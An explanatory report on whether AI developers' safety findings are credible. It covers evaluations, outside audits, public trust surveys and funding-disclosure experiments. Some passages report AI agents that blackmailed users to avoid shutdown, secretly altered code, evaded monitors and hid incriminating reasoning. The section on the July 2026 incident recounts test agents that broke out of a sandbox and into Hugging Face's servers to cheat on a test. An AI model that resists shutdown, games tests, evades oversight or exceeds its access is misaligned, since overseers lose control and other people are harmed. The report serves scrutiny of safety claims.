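# AI developers' hiring, public statements and the credibility of their safety research

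## What AI developers publish about safety, and who vouches for it

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train and release advanced AI models. Their safety research examines how dangerous those models might be and how well the protections around them work. They publish much of this research, some alongside each new model and some in periodic reports or on research blogs. Customers, investors, insurers and governments have reason to care whether the results are right, but few of them can check. The company that reports a model to be safe also earns money from its release, so readers look for other signs that the report is credible. They may consider who did and reviewed the work, whom the company has hired or dismissed, and how its leaders talk in public.

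### What safety research consists of

Much of it is testing. Researchers give a model questions or tasks, or place it in an invented situation, and analyse what it does.

Tests of dangerous abilities measure how much harm a model could do, or help someone else do, in fields such as hacking and biology. OpenAI uses one called ExploitGym, in which a model tries to find and exploit a security flaw in software. The testers switch off some of the protections in customers' versions, because a refusal would reveal little about the model's ability. The results help to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra, that Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls "Critical" in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and find ways to exploit them, without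 a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections in response.

Behaviour tests examine what a model does of its own accord. Many now involve agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues put agents into simulated high-stakes workplace situations. In earlier experiments of this kind, models had blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. In the newer ones, agents secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. OpenAI tested its model Astra in a more everyday simulation, built on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, and counted roughly half as many serious warnings as for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

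It is uncertain how far such results carry over to ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very hard to make sure the results are informative beyond the test settings. Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Mallen still thought the findings could be very meaningful, and saw fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

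Studies of safeguards test the filters that block harmful requests, the monitors that watch a model at work, and the security around it. Researchers attack these protections and record what gets through. OpenAI found Astra much harder than its predecessor to talk out of its restrictions. It also published a result that reflects badly on the model. OpenAI monitors models partly by reading the reasoning they write down as they work, and Astra was less likely to put anything incriminating there. When testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the monitors. OpenAI noted that it saw this mostly in tests where it had told the model to evade them.

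Developers publish results like these in a system card, which accompanies a new model and describes its tests and known risks. Anthropic also issues a risk report every three to six months, in which it uses the tests, the safeguards and the ways things could go wrong to argue for an overall level of risk and a decision on whether to continue. This takes more judgment than reporting a test score, so a reader can accept every number in the report and still reject its conclusion.

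### Why outsiders can rarely repeat it

To repeat one of these studies, an outside scientist would need the same model in the same condition, the details of the test and often the company's internal records, all of which the developer holds. The public cannot obtain a version of Astra with its protections off. Some models are not released at all. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a model somewhat more capable than its best released model at the time and had no plans to release it.

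Tests on released models are easier to repeat, and outside researchers run them. But a developer's published account seldom contains enough detail to judge its result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what is usually missing: the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusion holds more generally, and whether the company softened or withheld bad results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how most advanced models are built, protected and tested, especially models that companies use only internally.

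Developers may have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reported that the average company's score for openness fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used in training, and what happens to their models after release. The drop probably overstates how much companies' behavior changed, because the researchers also made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

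Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. They have trade secrets to protect, and publishing exactly how their safeguards fail would help people bypass them. Brundage and colleagues argue that, for these reasons, publishing more cannot solve the problem by itself. They want independent auditors to examine the confidential material and report on it, as auditors do with company accounts.

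### The people whose word supports a finding

Readers who cannot repeat a test have to take somebody's word for it. With AI developers, the word comes from four groups of people.

- The developer's own researchers design and run most of the tests, and write them up. They know the models best, and the developer pays their salaries. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group belongs here in spite of its name, since it consists of the company's own safety leaders, who make recommendations to management.
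- A safety committee, usually drawn from the board, has formal authority over safety decisions; OpenAI's can halt the release of a model. An advisory council is a looser body of invited experts, whose advice the developer may ignore.
- Outside assessors test the models or review the company's practices without being its employees. METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, are two of them. Governments have their own, among them the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
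- Executives and the press office present the results to the world, in launch announcements and interviews and in statements after something has gone wrong. Many people probably never meet a safety finding in any other form.

An outside assessor's work can be quite thorough. In 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release. It also had people spend three weeks attacking the internal monitoring at Anthropic and, later in the year, at OpenAI, and they found new weaknesses at both. METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports as well. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered the February 2026 report, the reviewers had five passages missing from the public version, the draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

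METR could therefore vouch for things that ordinary readers could not check, but it relied largely on material that Anthropic had supplied. This matters when several groups endorse the same finding. A researcher, a board member and an assessor may agree because each investigated separately, or because they all read the same internal documents. In the second case, their agreement adds much less evidence, since a gap in the documents would mislead all of them.

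### Credibility, trust, reliability and conflict of interest

Credibility is how far an audience believes a source or a finding. Reliability is how often a source's findings are correct and complete, whether or not anyone believes them. Suppose two developers each report that their model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The first report is correct but has no credibility, because its developer has misled the public before. Everybody believes the second because its developer employs famous scientists, but it is wrong because the testers overlooked something.

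Trust is the willingness to rely on a source without checking. It applies to the source as a whole, but people can find a single statement credible even when they distrust whoever made it. A reader who doubts most of what OpenAI publishes might still believe its claim that Astra can sometimes escape its monitors, since the company had little to gain by inventing the claim.

One reassuring finding in Anthropic's risk reports did not hold up. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts that the company rated one risk from its models as very low in February 2026, then raised the rating to low in August after finding a gap in its protection against biological and chemical weapons. For eleven months the filters had not run on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access,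 and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched these and found no clearly concerning misuse. The February report was wrong because Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, and readers could not have noticed the omission. The correction is some evidence that Anthropic looks for its own mistakes and admits them. But the company also concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely, which is a reason to trust its current ratings slightly less.

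The US Institute of Medicine defines a conflict of interest as "circumstances that create a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one, a definition quoted in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017). For a safety researcher, the primary interest is to find out whether the model is dangerous. The secondary interest might be the company's revenue, a release date, a friend's project or the researcher's own job. Besley and colleagues also count avoiding harm as a benefit, so wanting to avoid a scandal would be a secondary interest too.

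Under this definition, a conflict of interest comes from a person's position and requires no misconduct. Someone who has one may still judge well. It is therefore easy to establish that a developer's researchers have a conflict of interest, but this does not show that any particular finding is false. Anthropic had the same stake in a reassuring answer in February, when it got its rating wrong, as it did in August, when it corrected the rating.

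### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model on ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work without internet access, but they got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their tasks. OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents, most of them running on the research model, ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes the incident to models trying to cheat on a test, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he sees no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

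Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and disclosed it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity in their own network, but they did not connect it with Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed OpenAI's recent restructuring, stresses that OpenAI recognised its own models only after Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI gives the same order of events in its chronology, but attributes the discovery to its own alert rather than to Hugging Face's announcement.

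OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff looked into an alert about the agents and advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI published these facts itself in a technical report on 26 August, and conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) more bluntly described warnings that the company had missed or failed to act on.

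Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack. The public knows about OpenAI's side only from OpenAI and the few outsiders it gave access, including Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Nobody else can rerun the test, because OpenAI has encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. OpenAI also changed its description of the model, first calling it a "pre-release model" (OpenAI, 2026) and adding a week later that it had never meant to release it.

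### Two questions about belief

Experiments and surveys can help to show whether a developer's hiring and public statements change how far people believe its safety findings. Whether the hiring and statements are good grounds for belief is a separate question, which the audience's reaction can't settle. They are good grounds if developers who hire or speak in these ways tend to publish findings that are correct and complete.

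Not For Private Gain noted, for example, that OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure a few days before the break-in. Many readers will trust the company's safety reports less after hearing this. Whether they should depends on why he left and whether the testing got worse or the reports less frank as a result, and news of the departure alone does not show either. Conversely, if a company quietly stopped publishing its adverse findings, its reports would become less reliable without losing credibility.

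Besley and colleagues measured how people judge a study with an industry partner, but made no claim about whether the choice of partners keeps bias out. Brundage and colleagues write of "well-calibrated trust", which is trust in proportion to how far a developer deserves it. By that standard, disbelieving a sound report is as much a mistake as believing a faulty one.

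## How knowing who did the research changes what people believe

Researchers can test how much a source matters by showing people the same study and changing only the lines that name its funders or authors. If readers are assigned to versions at random, a clear difference in belief between the groups must come from those lines. Most such experiments concern medicine, food and tobacco, where companies have paid for research on their own products for decades.

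### Doctors reading drug trials

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, tested this on American internists, doctors who treat adults. Of the 503 they approached, 269 took part. Each doctor read three abstracts about trials of fictional drugs for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina.

The researchers wrote nine versions of every abstract, combining three levels of rigour with three funding statements. The most rigorous trial of the cholesterol drug ran for three years at 12 centres and counted deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking the drug. The weakest trial lasted four months and measured only cholesterol, and everyone knew who was taking the drug. One funding statement named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research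 agency. Another named a drug company and, according to Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?*, added that the lead author was a consultant to it. The remaining abstracts named no funder.

Rigour had the largest effect. The doctors scored each trial from 1 to 7, and the odds of a higher score for rigour were nearly eight times as great for the strongest trials as for the weakest. The odds of greater willingness to prescribe the drug were nearly five times as great. Funding had a smaller effect, but not a trivial one. Compared with company funding, NIH funding roughly doubled the odds of a higher score for rigour, for confidence in the results and for willingness to prescribe. (Doubling the odds of something that happens half the time makes it happen two-thirds of the time.)

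Some of that gap may reflect admiration for the NIH rather than suspicion of companies. The agency turns down most proposals, so doctors could reasonably take its money as a mark of quality. But that can't explain all of it, because the doctors also rated company-funded trials below trials with no stated funder, as The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out. The effect of the company's grant is harder to separate from that of the author's consulting work, since the same abstracts disclosed both.

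An earlier trial varied the authors' employer, which is closer to the situation of an AI developer whose own staff write its safety reports. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes the trial, in which readers of the medical journal *BMJ* were sent an article on shingles. In one version, the authors declared that they worked for a drug company, which was fictitious. In the other, they were care-centre clinicians who had no competing interests. Readers found the company employees' version less valid and less believable.

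### Trials that found no clear effect

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, got a different result with 395 Dutch psychiatrists. Each read one abstract about an invented antipsychotic drug, and half the versions disclosed a company grant and a consulting tie. On a 10-point scale, the psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility at 4.64 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it. The difference could easily be chance, and the data make a true drop of more than about half a point unlikely.

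The psychiatrists did react to the trial's result. Half read that the new drug beat the standard treatment, and half read that it was no better. They rated the unfavourable result 5.10 for credibility and the favourable one 4.29. Tijdink and colleagues suspect that psychiatrists know how often unfavourable trials go unpublished and have become wary of favourable ones. But the unfavourable version also reported severe side effects, which may have made it more realistic.

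In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 354 French general practitioners one abstract each to read. They drew these from 75 real abstracts of company-funded trials with favourable results, and disguised the drugs and authors. The doctors' average confidence in the conclusions, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 3.6 when the abstract mentioned neither funding nor conflicts of interest, 3.8 when it named the funder, and 3.2 when it also listed the authors' ties to the company.

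None of these differences was statistically clear, but the French trial was too small to detect a modest effect. Its results are compatible with a fall of as much as 1.3 points from disclosing both the funder and the authors' ties. The same disclosure lowered the doctors' estimate of the drug's benefit from 5.0 to 4.1, which was just short of statistical significance. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't show that doctors ignore the source.

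Several differences in design might explain the conflict with Kesselheim and colleagues. Kesselheim's internists knew that the study was about funding disclosure, as NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) notes, while the Dutch and French doctors had only a general description of their trials' purpose. The internists also read three abstracts with different funding statements, which made the contrast easy to see. Neither European trial included an abstract with public funding, so neither could reproduce the twofold gap between NIH and industry funding.

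Tijdink and colleagues also suggest that their psychiatrists may have assumed a company was paying for a trial of a new drug, whether or not the abstract mentioned one. If so, both groups had already made the same allowance for company funding and learned nothing new from the disclosure. Some may also have missed the disclosure line. Anyone measuring how disclosure affects readers of AI safety reports would face the same difficulty.

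A system card has the developer's name on its cover, so readers have probably adjusted for the source as much as they are going to before they reach the first result. Reminding them who ran the tests might then change little, even if they strongly distrust the developer.

### Adding respected partners to a company

Developers rarely present their safety work as theirs alone. They appoint professors to councils and invite outside assessors. Besley and colleagues ran the closest experiments to this kind of collaboration in 2015. They told American adults about a proposed study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful, and varied only who would carry it out. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, the government's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. Each person read about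 one of the 15 possible combinations, which ranged from a single partner to all four.

The 526 people in this experiment then rated the partnership's fairness on a 7-point scale. The rating averaged their responses to seven statements about matters such as whether the partners would listen to each other, use the best evidence and hide findings that did not suit them. Another 627 people rated a study of genetically modified grain, with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in place of the CDC. The table gives the average fairness scores for some of the combinations.

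| Partners | Trans fats (526 people) | Modified grain (627 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Company alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Company and campaign group | 4.18 | 4.01 |
| Company and university | 4.23 | 4.20 |
| Company, university and agency | 4.23 | 3.95 |
| All four partners | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| Agency alone | 4.91 | 4.97 |
| University alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| Campaign group alone | 5.42 | 5.12 |
| University and campaign group | 5.48 | 5.32 |

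In the trans fats study, a partnership between the company and Purdue scored 0.59 points higher than the company alone but 0.94 lower than Purdue alone. All four partners together scored 4.56, still 0.61 below Purdue alone. Only 26 to 44 people rated each combination, so many of the differences between them could be due to chance.

Besley and colleagues therefore also used regression, which uses all 526 answers to estimate each partner's effect while holding the other partners constant. Including Kellogg's lowered the fairness score by 0.92 points, and including the campaign group raised it by 0.41. Purdue's estimated effect was +0.21, which might be chance, and the CDC's was close to zero. From a baseline of 4.88, the model's prediction for all four partners together is 4.88 − 0.92 + 0.21 − 0.02 + 0.41 = 4.56, the same as the average score people gave. In the grain study, the company lowered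 the score by 0.73 and the campaign group raised it by 0.27, while the university and the agency had no clear effect.

These results are only mildly encouraging for a company that wants to be believed. Respected partners do help, but no single partner made up for the company's presence in either experiment. Besley and colleagues saw little sign that particular combinations of partners worked better than their separate effects would predict, so adding a university did not seem to convince people that a partnership was free of the company's influence. They had also chosen organisations that students in a preliminary test liked better than others of the same type, so a less popular food company might have done more damage.

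The campaign group, the Union of Concerned Scientists, was the only partner that clearly raised perceived fairness in both experiments. People may have expected it to object if the company tried to distort the results. If so, an AI developer would gain more from including a known critic than from including another distinguished university. But the experiments used only one organisation of each type, so the effect may be specific to the Union of Concerned Scientists and not apply to other campaign groups.

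In a third experiment, 222 people described the strengths and weaknesses of a partnership in their own words. When the partnership included Kellogg's, 77% made a negative comment, compared with 28% when it didn't. Many wrote that the company had a financial interest in the outcome, and one was reminded of the tobacco industry. About 30% of those who read about Kellogg's thought the other partners might restrain it, although some only hoped so. They had the most confidence in Purdue, which is odd because Purdue had little effect on the scores. A few thought Kellogg's could easily manipulate the CDC.

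### Fairness when people cannot judge the result

Besley and colleagues explain their findings with a theory from social psychology called procedural fairness. It holds that people will often accept a decision, even one against their interests, if they think the procedure was fair. In a fair procedure, those in charge give the people affected a say, avoid bias and treat others with respect. Besley and colleagues treat a scientific study as such a decision. A reader without the time or training to check the science can still ask whether the right people took part.

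They tested this with three statements about using the results: that the person would make decisions about diet based on the study, that government should pay attention to it, and that the person would share it with others. They call this measure legitimacy. In the trans fats study, Kellogg's involvement lowered legitimacy by about 0.61 points through its effect on perceived fairness. Once the analysis took fairness into account, the company had no clear effect of its own. This fits the theory well, but it does not prove that a sense of unfairness caused people to reject the research. They could just as well have disliked the study first and then rated everything about it badly. Also, one of the fairness statements was about whether the partners would slant the research to favour industry, and naming a food company as a partner encourages people to say they would.

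The theory also predicts when procedure should matter less. Earlier studies that Besley and colleagues cite found that fair procedures have little effect on people who are morally certain which outcome is right. People may also discount a result simply because they disagree with it if they learn it before they learn how it came about. Participants in the food experiments had no result to disagree with because the studies were only proposals.

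### Tobacco money and a separate foundation

A company can also pay for research through another organisation. *The UK public’s trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* surveyed 1,580 British adults in October 2020 and analysed responses from 1,337 of them. Each participant read about one of three organisations: Philip Morris International, a tobacco company; the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris had launched and funded; or Cancer Research UK, a charity. The description of the foundation did not say who funded it.

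The researchers combined four questions into a trust score. Cancer Research UK scored 5.79, the foundation 5.04 and Philip Morris 4.66. They then told the foundation group about the tobacco funding and asked them again. Trust in the scientists' honesty, in the research and in the foundation's use of it each fell by a fairly small but statistically significant amount. Trust in the scientists' competence did not change measurably.

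The same people answered before and after, so some may have lowered their scores because they guessed that the researchers expected it. Still, the difference between the competence and honesty scores makes sense. Learning who pays a scientist gives you no reason to doubt that the scientist can run an experiment, but it may make you wonder which experiments the scientist would choose and what would happen to an unwelcome result.

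### What Americans say about industry funding

In January 2019, the Pew Research Center asked 2,226 American adults how hearing that scientific research "has been funded by an industry group" affected their trust in the findings. According to Pew's *Survey question wording and topline* (2019), 58% said it made them trust the findings less, 32% said it made no difference and 10% said it made them trust the findings more. Responses to government funding were more evenly divided, with 28% saying it lowered their trust and 23% saying it raised it.

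Of the same people, 57% said they would trust findings more if the data were public, and 52% said they would if an independent committee had reviewed the findings. People who knew more about science were more suspicious of industry. Pew Research Center reported that 80% of those who did well on a science quiz trusted industry-funded findings less, compared with 30% of those who did badly.

These answers show what people think they would do, which may not be what they do. The Dutch psychiatrists gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 when asked how far they agreed that drug company funding harms the validity of results, yet they rated the company-funded abstract about as credible as the other. Pew's 58% is therefore good evidence that most Americans disapprove of industry funding, but weaker evidence that most would rate a study as less credible because of it.

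### AI scientists and AI companies

Before the incidents of 2026, Americans already trusted AI scientists less than they trusted scientists in general. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) used national surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which people rated scientists on 13 qualities from 1 to 5 (most favourable). In the February 2025 survey of 1,716 people, AI scientists averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness and scientists in general averaged 3.56. Climate scientists had averaged 3.62 in a November 2023 survey of 1,538 people.

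The gap was much smaller for competence, where AI scientists scored 3.65 and scientists in general scored 3.91. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, at 2.33. People also thought AI scientists were less likely than other scientists to share their values. The two groups scored almost the same on whether their field prevents fraud. Liberals and conservatives differed by only 0.28 points in their overall view of AI science in 2025, compared with 0.85 for science in general, so this distrust is not mainly partisan. The surveys asked about AI scientists as a whole, so they cannot show how much of the distrust arises because many AI scientists work for companies.

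Polls about the companies themselves are less favourable still. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults from 18 to 29 June 2026, during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to judge the safety of AI models, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and more than half chose neither. In the same survey, 43% thought that AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% saw them as genuine attempts to protect the public. This second question is close to one about whether the companies put safety before profit, although it concerns their lobbying rather than their research.

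Anthropic found similar results in its own, much larger survey. Tokenfeed reports that the company polled 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and that 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

Most adults distrust AI companies, and even more distrust the government to regulate AI. In February 2026, Pew asked how much confidence people had in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly" (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that, of 5,119 adults, 59% distrusted the companies and 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI. Verasight's respondents preferred the government when they had to compare it with one named company on one task, whereas Pew's respondents rated the companies and the government separately, and on different tasks.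 Someone can think that the government regulates badly and still prefer its judgment of a model to that of the company selling it.

Support for outside testing is strong however pollsters ask about it. In Verasight's survey, 89% agreed that companies should have to submit their most powerful models to independent review, though such a proposal is easy to agree with when the question offers no alternative. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests, a figure that the campaign group Public Citizen quotes, and only 16% thought each company should be allowed to make its own rules.

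Two advocacy groups asked voters to choose between required and voluntary checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing by companies and 12% no testing before release, as reported in The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred required to voluntary review by nearly three to one. Both groups campaign on AI policy, and a poll's wording can favor a campaign's position. In a June questionnaire, for example, AIPI mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks when it introduced government testing. But both groups' results agree with those of pollsters who have less at stake.

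All these American polls predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they cannot show how the incident affected trust. They also don't represent opinion worldwide. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found distrust of AI brands almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. In Africa, South America and Asia, the share of people who trusted these brands exceeded the share who did not by around 50 percentage points. These figures measure trust in products such as ChatGPT, though, and people may like a chatbot without having any opinion on its maker's safety research.

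### What carries over from medicine and food

None of the experiments above varied an AI developer's staff, safety committee, outside assessor or public statements. The polls measure attitudes to AI companies, but pollsters did not show respondents a safety finding and ask whether it was true. The claim that a developer's choice of people affects whether the public believes its findings therefore rests on analogy with drugs, food and tobacco.

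One important similarity is that most people cannot check either a safety test or a study of trans fats, so they have the same reason to judge both by who took part. Their doubts also seem similar, since tobacco funding lowered trust in scientists' honesty but not in their competence, and Americans rate AI scientists nearly as competent as other scientists but much less trustworthy. If that pattern holds for developers, hiring a famous researcher may do less for their credibility than they hope, because the public already considers them competent.

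Most safety research on an unreleased model needs the developer's cooperation, whereas a food study can leave the food company out. The useful comparison for AI is therefore between a company alone and a company with partners, and adding partners produced moderate gains. These gains may not carry over to an advisory council, because Purdue and the campaign group were to carry out the research themselves, while a council member might only read about it afterwards. Besley and colleagues list independent advisory boards among the procedures that still need testing.

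Readers of AI safety reports also have less information than the internists did. The internists could see from an abstract how long a trial had lasted and what it had measured, and they gave these facts more weight than the funding. Developers often leave out comparable details. Readers might then give more weight to the source, or they might suspend judgment.

The analogy is also shaky for unfavourable results. A drug company loses sales if its drug fails, so people readily believe it when it reports a failure. An AI developer that reports a dangerous ability in its model may lose customers, but it also advertises how capable the model is. People who suspect that the developer wants to advertise would not give its report the credit that the psychiatrists gave to disappointing trials.

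A direct experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could give people the same passage from a system card and vary who ran the test: the developer's employees, an assessor the developer paid, or a government institute. Some versions could also mention a safety committee or a well-known critic. It would be worth varying the quality of the test too, as Kesselheim and colleagues did, to see whether a respected name makes people more willing to believe weak evidence.

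## Whether a company's involvement is a good reason to doubt a finding

The doctors and survey respondents who gave company research less credit may have been right to do so. The usual argument on their side, put in terms of AI developers, goes like this:

1. A developer gains more from some findings about its models than from others.
2. That gain can influence what the developer asks, measures and publishes.
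3. Readers cannot see what the developer left out.
4. A reassuring finding from a developer therefore deserves less weight than the same finding from someone with nothing to gain.

A company's involvement is a reason to give a finding less weight, but it doesn't show that the finding is false. How much less weight the finding deserves depends mostly on how often the developer's interest changes what it reports, which outsiders can rarely observe.

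### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being safe before anyone tests it. An honestly conducted test gives a reassuring result for 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones.

Of 2,000 such models, 1,400 would be safe and 600 unsafe. Honest testers would issue reassuring reports on 1,330 of the safe models and 120 of the unsafe ones. Of these 1,450 reports, 1,330 would be right, so a reassuring report raises the chance that a model is safe from 70% to about 92%.

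Suppose instead that the developer turns half of all its adverse findings into reassuring reports. It might rerun a test under gentler conditions, for example, or dismiss a worrying result as a quirk of the set-up. The honest tests produced 550 adverse findings, 70 about safe models and 480 about unsafe ones. Adding half of each group to the reassuring reports brings their total to 1,725, of which 1,365 are right. Given a reassuring report, the chance that the model is safe is then only about 79%.

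The remaining adverse reports are as reliable as before, because the developer removed some adverse findings but had no reason to invent any. Of the 275 that remain, 240 concern unsafe models, so an adverse report raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 30% to about 87%, the same as in the honest tests.

The last column of the table covers a developer with the opposite motive, which turns half of its reassuring findings into adverse reports.

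| | Honest reports | Half of adverse findings turned reassuring | Half of reassuring findings turned adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the model is safe after a reassuring report | 92% | 79% | 92% |
| Chance the model is unsafe after an adverse report | 87% | 87% | 42% |

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answers. It multiplies the odds that the model is safe, here 70 to 30, by the ratio of the report's probability if the model is safe to its probability if the model is unsafe. If the developer turns a share *d* of its adverse findings into reassuring reports, the ratio for a reassuring report is (0.95 + 0.05*d*) ÷ (0.20 + 0.80*d*). This is 4.75 for an honest developer and about 1.6 when *d* is a half. The ratio falls to 1, making the report worthless as evidence, only when *d* is 1 and the developer never reports bad news.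 Even a rather unreliable developer's reassurance is therefore weak evidence of safety, and it would be a mistake to read it as a sign of danger.

A developer can weaken its reports just as much without misdescribing any result. Suppose it runs five independent tests and, if any are reassuring, publishes only one of those results. An unsafe model will pass at least one of the five tests about 67% of the time, so the published report raises the chance that the model is safe only to about 78%.

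Readers don't usually know which kind of developer they are dealing with. Someone who thought the honest developer and the one that turns half its adverse findings into favourable ones were equally likely would be about 85% confident in the finding. Evidence about the developer's habits can raise or lower that figure, which is how a company's staff, committees and outside assessors could reasonably affect belief in a finding they did not produce.

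### When a developer gains from alarm

A developer that wants to sell its model has an obvious reason to report that it is safe. Alarming findings can also benefit the developer, because they advertise what the model can do and might lead to rules that only large developers can afford to follow.

If a company benefits from causing alarm, its adverse reports are the ones to discount instead. In the table's last column, an adverse report raises the chance that a model is unsafe only from 30% to 42%, while a reassuring report keeps its full weight. The common advice to believe companies when they admit something bad is sound only if the admission harms their interests.

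A company can have both motives at once. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos because of cybersecurity risks. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that many regarded this as an attempt to be responsible. Withholding a model loses sales, which is some reason to think Anthropic believed its own warning. But the decision also publicized how capable the model was. A reader who can't tell which motive was stronger should discount such a warning a little, though probably less than a reassurance that came with a product launch.

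### Sponsorship and results in medicine

Medicine offers the best evidence on whether a company's interest changes results, because drug companies and public bodies often fund trials of similar treatments. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical research, gathered 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

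The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reports that company-sponsored studies found the product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies did, and that their overall conclusions favoured it 1.34 times as often. If 50 in every 100 independent studies had favourable results and 50 had favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64 and 67. Either gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as only moderate for results and low for conclusions.

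The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, such as whether patients were properly assigned to treatments at random, and better on blinding (keeping doctors and patients from knowing who receives which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than in other studies, and a reader who checked only the methods would have missed this.

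Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable results, through biases that the standard checks do not detect. Part of the gap could also arise because companies drop weak drugs early and pay for large trials only of those that already look promising. Readers would have no reason to discount results that were more favourable because the drugs were better. But the mismatch between results and conclusions supports Lundh and colleagues, since picking good drugs would not explain it.

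The gap also appears among trials that all had some company money. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 of these. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded with others. This doesn't prove that a second funder makes a trial less biased, because companies may share the cost of trials they expect to fail.

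For AI safety, the figures on harm ought to matter most, because safety research looks for harm. The Cochrane review offers little evidence on this, since only four papers compared how sponsored and other studies reported harms, and their combined ratio of 1.37 could plausibly be anything from 0.64 to 2.93. Research on sugary drinks is more suggestive. In *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, Heiss and Freiling (2026) cite an earlier comparison in which most industry-sponsored studies found no effect on weight or diabetes, while nearly all independent ones found a link.

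### How companies influence research on technology

Nobody has a count like Cochrane's for technology companies, and Heiss and Freiling were still calling for one in February 2026. The fullest account of how these companies influence research is *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, an essay by Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025). It describes methods that mostly involve no fraud, and its examples come largely from social media.

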